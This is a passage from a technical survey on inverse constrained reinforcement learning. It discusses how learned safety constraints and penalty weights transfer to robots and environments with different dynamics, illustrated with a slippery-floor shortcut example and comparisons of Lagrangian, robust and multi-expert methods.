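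Qadri and colleagues expect even this planner to be too cautious if the source system is only moderately agile. They argue that the states from which it cannot avoid the learned set include all the states from which it cannot avoid failure, and possibly more. But there are no extra states in the cases they analyse, because the less agile system has only a subset of the more agile system's controls. The more agile system can copy any manoeuvre that keeps the less agile one safe, so the manoeuvre never passes through a state from which the more agile system could not escape. A constraint learned from the better-braking cart therefore does not make the planner too cautious with the worse-braking one, provided the planner knows how weak the new brakes are.

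Whether failure is inevitable depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If a state counts as unsafe whenever every policy from it carries some risk, lowering the slip probability from 0.5 to 0.2 leaves the set of unsafe states unchanged but raises a penalty's exactness threshold from 8 to 20. A learned ban therefore stays correct under many changes in probability that make a fixed penalty weight inadequate. It can become wrong when changes such as new brakes or a tighter turning circle alter what the agent can do.

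Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the less agile car by up to 0.7. Both faced disturbances of up to 0.6 along each axis. From about 200 demonstrations per car, the learner inferred sets that resembled the tubes the researchers had computed separately, and the less agile car had the larger tube. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts rarely visited. To train policies under the learned constraint, they used a large fixed penalty. They did not train either car with the other's constraint, so their analysis of transfer is purely theoretical.

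As a remedy, they propose learning one constraint for each of several systems and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For carts that brake at 2 and 4 m/s², this leaves the set for the cart with better brakes, which still extends half a metre from the ledge at 2 m/s. The method comes close to the true failure set only if some demonstrator can stop or turn away almost at once.

### Transfers to other robots and objects

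Two older experiments did move a learned constraint to a system with different dynamics. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues learned from a simulated four-legged ant that its horizontal position had to stay above −3. They then applied this constraint to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle. For the point robot, they first retrained the constraint on the two position coordinates alone, because the rest of the ant's state has no counterpart there. They solved a new constrained problem for each robot, including a new multiplier, and both robots reached the expert's level of reward over five random seeds.

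Two baselines failed the same test. One learned its constraint with a plain classifier, and the other included a learned score in the reward. Their agents committed no violations but earned less reward in the constrained environment than an agent trained without any constraint, which suggests that the learned functions ruled out far too much behavior.

The disabled ant is the closer of the two to a pure change in dynamics, since its body responds differently to the same actions while its task stays the same. It is also an easy case, because a position limit adds few inevitable failures for a robot that can stop quickly, and because disabling legs makes the target less agile than the source, which is when a learned tube does the least harm.

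In 2023, Jang and colleagues ran a harder test with their tray-carrying robot. Their method learned from demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and they tested it with new objects that tip differently. It succeeded in 89.1% of 6,000 simulated trials, half of which used random start and goal positions. Several rival methods did about as well with the bar near the demonstrated positions, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. A real robot arm that had learned from 16 demonstrations with the bar also carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far.

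Jang and colleagues attribute the competing methods' failures to learned constraints that still contained parts of the old task. In a separate set of 100 simulated reaching problems, the constraint learned by their method had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while those learned by the competing methods correlated strongly with it. These results are good evidence that the choice of learned function matters under new dynamics. They do not test a fixed weight, because Jang and colleagues' procedure solves for a new multiplier in each new setting.

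Such tests are not routine. Yue and colleagues observe that ICRL papers mostly apply the inferred constraint in the environment where they learned it, and two recent papers do the same. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds safety filters on the result about tubes. With its filter, a robot that can stop instantly, whose tube is just the obstacle, had no collisions, while a simulated quadrotor collided in 17% of runs. Each of the paper's four systems had the same dynamics in training and testing.

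*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for inferring constraints when the dynamics are not known in advance. The method fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations and uses it to simulate small changes to the expert's actions. If a changed run would have earned more reward, the method treats that run as violating the constraint. When the form of the constraint was known, a simpler version that also uses learned dynamics estimated the position limit as −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant. The true limit was −3 for both.

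Zhang and colleagues also test each constraint in the system it was learned from. Their main method raises the average learned cost along an entire suspect run, which can include safe steps leading up to the violation. The source system's dynamics determine which steps those are, so a constraint learned this way may partly reflect those dynamics, much as a tube does.

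## Solving for the weight again in the new environment

A designer who trusts the learned function but not its weight can keep the one and replace the other. Hugessen and colleagues recommend this for new tasks, and it works just as well for new floors. The learned function $\hat c$ becomes the cost, the expert's average learned cost in the source becomes the budget $\hat d$, and the agent solves

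$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\hat c}(\pi,P')\le\hat d.$$

If $\hat c$ is the true cost times a constant, the expert's average is the true budget times the same constant, so the constant cancels.

### Setting the budget

In the earlier example without entropy, a learned cost of 8 per slip gave a budget of 0.8. On the drier floor with $p=0.2$, the new multiplier was 2.5 and the robot crossed on half its trips, as it should.

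If the designer forgets to convert the budget and leaves it at 0.1, the robot may slip only once in 80 trips, so it crosses on 6.25% of trips and earns 6.25 points instead of 8. The multiplier is still 2.5, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. Leaving the budget unconverted is unsafe if the learned cost is 0.5 per slip, because a budget of 0.1 would then let the robot cross on every trip and slip at twice the true limit.

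Kim and colleagues keep the units matched during learning by recomputing the expert's cost whenever their algorithm changes the cost function. A designer who uses the final function in a new environment also needs the expert's cost under that function.

The budget also has sampling error, because it is estimated from the demonstrations. In 100 trips the expert slips ten times on average, but 7 or 13 slips would not be unusual. Seven slips give a budget of 0.56 and a crossing share of 35% on the drier floor, while 13 give a budget of 1.04 and a share of 65%. A hard constraint avoids both problems because its budget is zero in any units.

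### Raising and lowering the multiplier

The usual way to find the new multiplier is a dual update, which repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy in the target environment on the reward $r-\lambda\hat c$.
2. Measure its average learned cost, $\hat J$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J-\hat d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The multiplier rises when the cost is over the budget and falls when it is under.

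On the drier floor, the multiplier starts at the old penalty, $\lambda=1$, with a step size of 0.5. The robot crosses every time, at an average learned cost of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the multiplier rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per round. After four rounds it reaches 2.6, where the shortcut is worth 5.84, and the robot switches to the detour. That lowers the multiplier to 2.2, so the robot crosses again, and it alternates between the two routes from then on.

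A robot that picks one of these later policies at random for each trip crosses half the time, as it should. The last policy alone would either always cross or never cross. Kim and colleagues' algorithm therefore returns a uniform mixture of all the policies it trained. The mixture includes the early policies, so after 20 rounds in this example it still crosses on 60% of trips.

As long as the multiplier stays above zero, the excess cost summed over all rounds equals the total rise in the multiplier divided by the step size. Here that is 1.6/0.5 = 3.2 learned units. With a step size of 0.05, the robot would exceed the budget in 38 rounds instead of four.

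Starting the multiplier too high avoids this but reduces reward. The bound of 40 per slip derived earlier equals 5 in learned units. If the multiplier starts at 5, the robot takes the detour for seven rounds, without a slip, before the multiplier drops below 2.5. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning, gives similar advice: a high initial multiplier makes exploration safer but can interfere with the task, and a high learning rate for the multiplier causes oscillation while a low one slows training.

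### What the update needs

Solving for the weight again requires that some policy in the target environment meet the budget. If the detour there leads to a slip with probability 0.15 and the shortcut with probability 0.2, no policy can keep slips to 0.1 per trip, and the multiplier grows without bound. The robot still ends up on the less slippery route, but if the floor later dries out, the multiplier has to come back down first, and the robot takes needless detours until it does.

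The update also needs either a model of the target's dynamics or data from the target. With an accurate model, all the violations above happen in simulation. To handle inaccurate models, Ma and colleagues add an allowance for model error to the predicted cost of each action. If the allowance is large enough, any policy that meets the budget in the model also meets it in reality, including every policy tried during training. For small problems they give a formula in which the allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action. In a maze with 49 cells and eight moves, reducing it to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 6,300 trials of every move in every cell, and the method then multiplies the result by a bound on future cost. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an allowance large enough to guarantee safety may rule out every policy. In practice they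 use a smaller one and adjust its scale according to the measured cost, which no longer guarantees that policies meet the budget.

The cost is hard to measure accurately from a few episodes. Ma and colleagues estimate it from a single episode in their larger problems. In the shortcut example, one trip has a learned cost of either 0 or 8, never 0.8. Even after 20 crossings at $p=0.2$, the estimated slip rate has a standard error of 0.09, about as large as the true budget.

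Adjusting the multiplier works worst when the constraint is hard and the risk is rare. With a budget of zero, the multiplier never falls, and it rises only after a slip. Suppose the penalty starts at 8 and each slip adds 10. At $p=0.1$ the threshold is 40, so the robot stops crossing after four slips, or about 40 crossings. At $p=0.01$ the threshold is 400, which takes 40 slips, or about 4,000 crossings. The robot therefore slips ten times as many times on the safer floor before it learns to avoid it. If the designer knows which actions lead to the forbidden state, removing those actions is better than using a multiplier.

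Some experimental evidence supports this worry about zero budgets. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the usual cost limit in simulated navigation tasks from 25 to zero, and the Lagrangian methods it used for comparison became too unstable to earn a reasonable reward. Its own method trains with a fixed weight and adjusts it only at test time. The agents made fewer safety errors at test time than in training, which the paper attributes to the adjustment. This is encouraging for solving for a weight after training, although the dynamics did not change between training and testing.

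### Oscillation and sensitivity

The update goes back decades, and so do complaints about its oscillation. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues explained the problem in the language of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past excess cost. The sum keeps growing until the cost is back at the budget, so it peaks at the moment when no further correction is needed, and the cost then falls too far. Their remedy computes the multiplier from three terms:

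$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e+K_I\textstyle\sum e+K_D\,\Delta\big),$$

where $e$ is the current excess, $\sum e$ is the running sum, $\Delta$ is the latest rise in cost and the $K$s are constants to tune. The first term reacts at once and the last reacts to a rise before the cost reaches the limit. They also point out that starting at exactly the optimal multiplier would not be enough, because the policy is only partly trained at each update and its cost keeps moving.

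Researchers are still working on this. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a component that estimates and compensates for disturbances. It reduced oscillation in simulation but has not yet been tested on real robots. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if an algorithm picks the exact best multiplier for a fixed policy instead of taking small steps, the multiplier jumps from zero to the largest allowed value as the cost crosses the budget, even when the cost estimate is perfect. A quadratic regulariser smooths the jump, but the penalty is then zero for any policy within its budget, so a robot that needs a multiplier of 2.5 would have to stay somewhat over budget to keep it.

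The most thorough recent comparison comes from Spoor and colleagues. On their eight simulated tasks, with two cost limits each, they compared the ordinary update, the version by Stooke and colleagues, and the best fixed weight from their sweep. Over the last 5% of training, the average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 cases with the ordinary update and in 7 with each of the other two. Some of these misses are tiny, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25, but one is 27.5 against a limit of 10. Results also varied widely between the ten seeds, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that break it. (They tried only one setting of the constants, with $K_D=0$, so better tuning might help the newer update.)

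The fixed weights' poor performance is the more telling result, because the experimenters tested each weight on the same task and limit they had chosen it for, with no change in dynamics. In one task, the limit was 25, but the chosen weight produced a cost of 4.75.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest multiplier that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. These environments differ in their robots and rewards as well as their dynamics, so the spread shows how poorly a weight transfers between environments in general, but not how much of that is due to dynamics.

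### Covering many floors at once

Some designers cannot collect data in the target or tolerate violations there. One option is a weight large enough for every floor they expect. As shown earlier, any weight above 40 per slip keeps the robot within its budget in the shortcut example, but when $p$ is above 0.1 the robot forgoes $0.4/p$ points per trip. That is 0.8 points at $p=0.5$ and nearly 4 just above $p=0.1$, so the loss is greatest where the shortcut is almost safe enough to use freely. (A ban has no such loss.)

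A robust policy loses less. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) look for a policy that maximizes reward while meeting the constraint even when the real dynamics differ from the training model. If the slip probability may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, such a policy is designed for 0.8 and crosses on 12.5% of trips, whatever the actual probability is.

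| Slip probability | New multiplier | Weight just above 40 | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | earns 8, cost 0.1 | earns 6, cost 0 | earns 6.5, cost 0.025 |
| 0.5 | earns 6.8, cost 0.1 | earns 6, cost 0 | earns 6.5, cost 0.06 |
| 0.8 | earns 6.5, cost 0.1 | earns 6, cost 0 | earns 6.5, cost 0.1 |

Sun and colleagues start from a known constraint, while Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification*, apply the same idea to inferring one. They found that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable enough to cause unsafe movements. Their method uses an opponent policy to simulate errors in the dynamics, and the learner trains a policy that stays safe against it. The method then adjusts the constraint until the learner's policies match the demonstrations. This requires no data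 from the target environment, but it protects only against changes that the opponent can simulate, and someone still has to choose how strong the opponent should be.

ROSARL, a method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, aims to make failure as unlikely as possible by computing a penalty from the environment. The exact formula needs quantities that are hard to estimate, so in practice the agent bases the penalty on the gap between the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. Because the agent recomputes this gap as it trains, the penalty can adapt to a new environment without a designer adjusting it.

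But the practical version also drops the division by controllability, the part of the formula that depends on slip rates. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow anyway as accidents lower the agent's value estimates, but it need not. In the shortcut example with $p=0.1$, a robot whose learned values lie between 0 and 10 sets the penalty at 10. It receives −10 in place of its reward when it slips, so crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average, and it keeps crossing. Dividing by the controllability of 0.1 would raise the penalty to 100, which is more than enough to stop it. However, very large penalties lengthened training in the paper's gridworld.

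A policy that takes the budget as an input can be adapted with less computation. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains agents that can follow limits they never trained with, but the dynamics stay the same. On a new floor, such an agent would still use the old slip rate, so with an input of 0.1 it would cross on 20% of trips however slippery the floor was. The designer could count slips on the drier floor and raise the input until the true rate reached 0.1, which happens at an input of 0.25. This would require searching over only one number, with no new training, though in larger problems the old policies might not include a good one for the new floor.

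### Demonstrations from several tasks

None of these methods can repair a learned function that penalises the wrong thing. More varied demonstrations can, but which errors they can correct depends on what varies between them.

Kim and colleagues vary the reward and keep the dynamics and the constraint the same. In their main test, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach ten goals in a maze whose walls it can walk through with a penalty. A constraint learned from one goal contained imaginary walls that blocked more than half of the other tasks, because the learner had no data showing that unvisited places were safe. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together matched the real walls in every cell of a 10 × 10 map.

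Demonstrations from experts with different goals help to infer constraints only if those goals take the experts to different places. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) combined 20 demonstrations from two kinds of expert, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks. Their method found the forbidden water tiles in a small grid, but it also marked as forbidden some harmless tiles that neither kind of expert had visited.

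Varying the reward on one floor cannot show whether a penalty belongs to slipping or to crossing. All policies on that floor satisfy the same balance equations, so a shaping term built from the floor's dynamics adds the same total to each of them. At $p=0.5$, a cost of 1 per slip and a cost of 0.5 per crossing give the same total for every policy, so more tasks on that floor would not distinguish them. Kim and colleagues prove a lemma that enough different experts, one for every combination of state and action, determine the constraint up to scale, but this is too optimistic for the discounted problems considered here.

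### Demonstrations from several environments

A second floor can. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who share a reward and an entropy term but face different dynamics. Each expert alone leaves one free number per state. A reward that explains both experts has to satisfy

$$\beta\log\pi_1-\gamma P_1v_1+v_1\;=\;\beta\log\pi_2-\gamma P_2v_2+v_2$$

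for every state and action, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ contain the free numbers. If these equations determine $v_1$ and $v_2$ up to a shared constant, they determine the reward up to a constant as well. One can check this by computing the rank of a matrix, provided the dynamics are known accurately. In a grid of 100 cells, two experts were enough when 20% of moves were random for one and 40% for the other.

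Sometimes no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. For example, if the state includes weather that the agent can't influence, a bonus for sunny days raises every policy's return equally and doesn't affect behaviour. But the reward doesn't always have to be fully identified. A reward that fits two experts also works in a third environment if observing an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues trained an optimal agent for a new wind pattern using four experts with different patterns, without identifying the reward.

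In the shortcut example with entropy, an expert with a fixed penalty per slip crosses far more often on the drier floor, while one with a fixed penalty per crossing behaves the same as before. We can therefore tell the two apart by observing how often they cross on the drier floor.

Experts with a shared budget may have no reward in common, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Such experts cross on 20% of trips at $p=0.5$ and on 50% at $p=0.2$. Ordinary IRL would explain their behavior on these two floors with a penalty of about 3.1 per crossing and 4.6 per slip, although the rule doesn't cover crossing. On a third floor with $p=0.8$, those penalties would lead the robot to cross on 6% of trips instead of the 12.5% that the budget allows.

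Giving each floor its own multiplier, as Kim and colleagues do for tasks, removes the contradiction but brings back the ambiguity, since a cost on crossing now fits both floors with multipliers of different sizes. The shared budget supplies the missing equation. If the learner tries a cost of $a$ per crossing and $b$ per slip, both experts must have the same average cost:

$$0.2\,(a+0.5b)=0.5\,(a+0.2b).$$

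The terms in $b$ cancel, which leaves $a=0$, so the cost must be on slipping. This works only if the budget binds on both floors. On a floor with $p=0.05$, crossing on every trip would use only half the budget. The rule does not affect the expert's behaviour there, so the expert's average cost shows only that the limit is at least that high.
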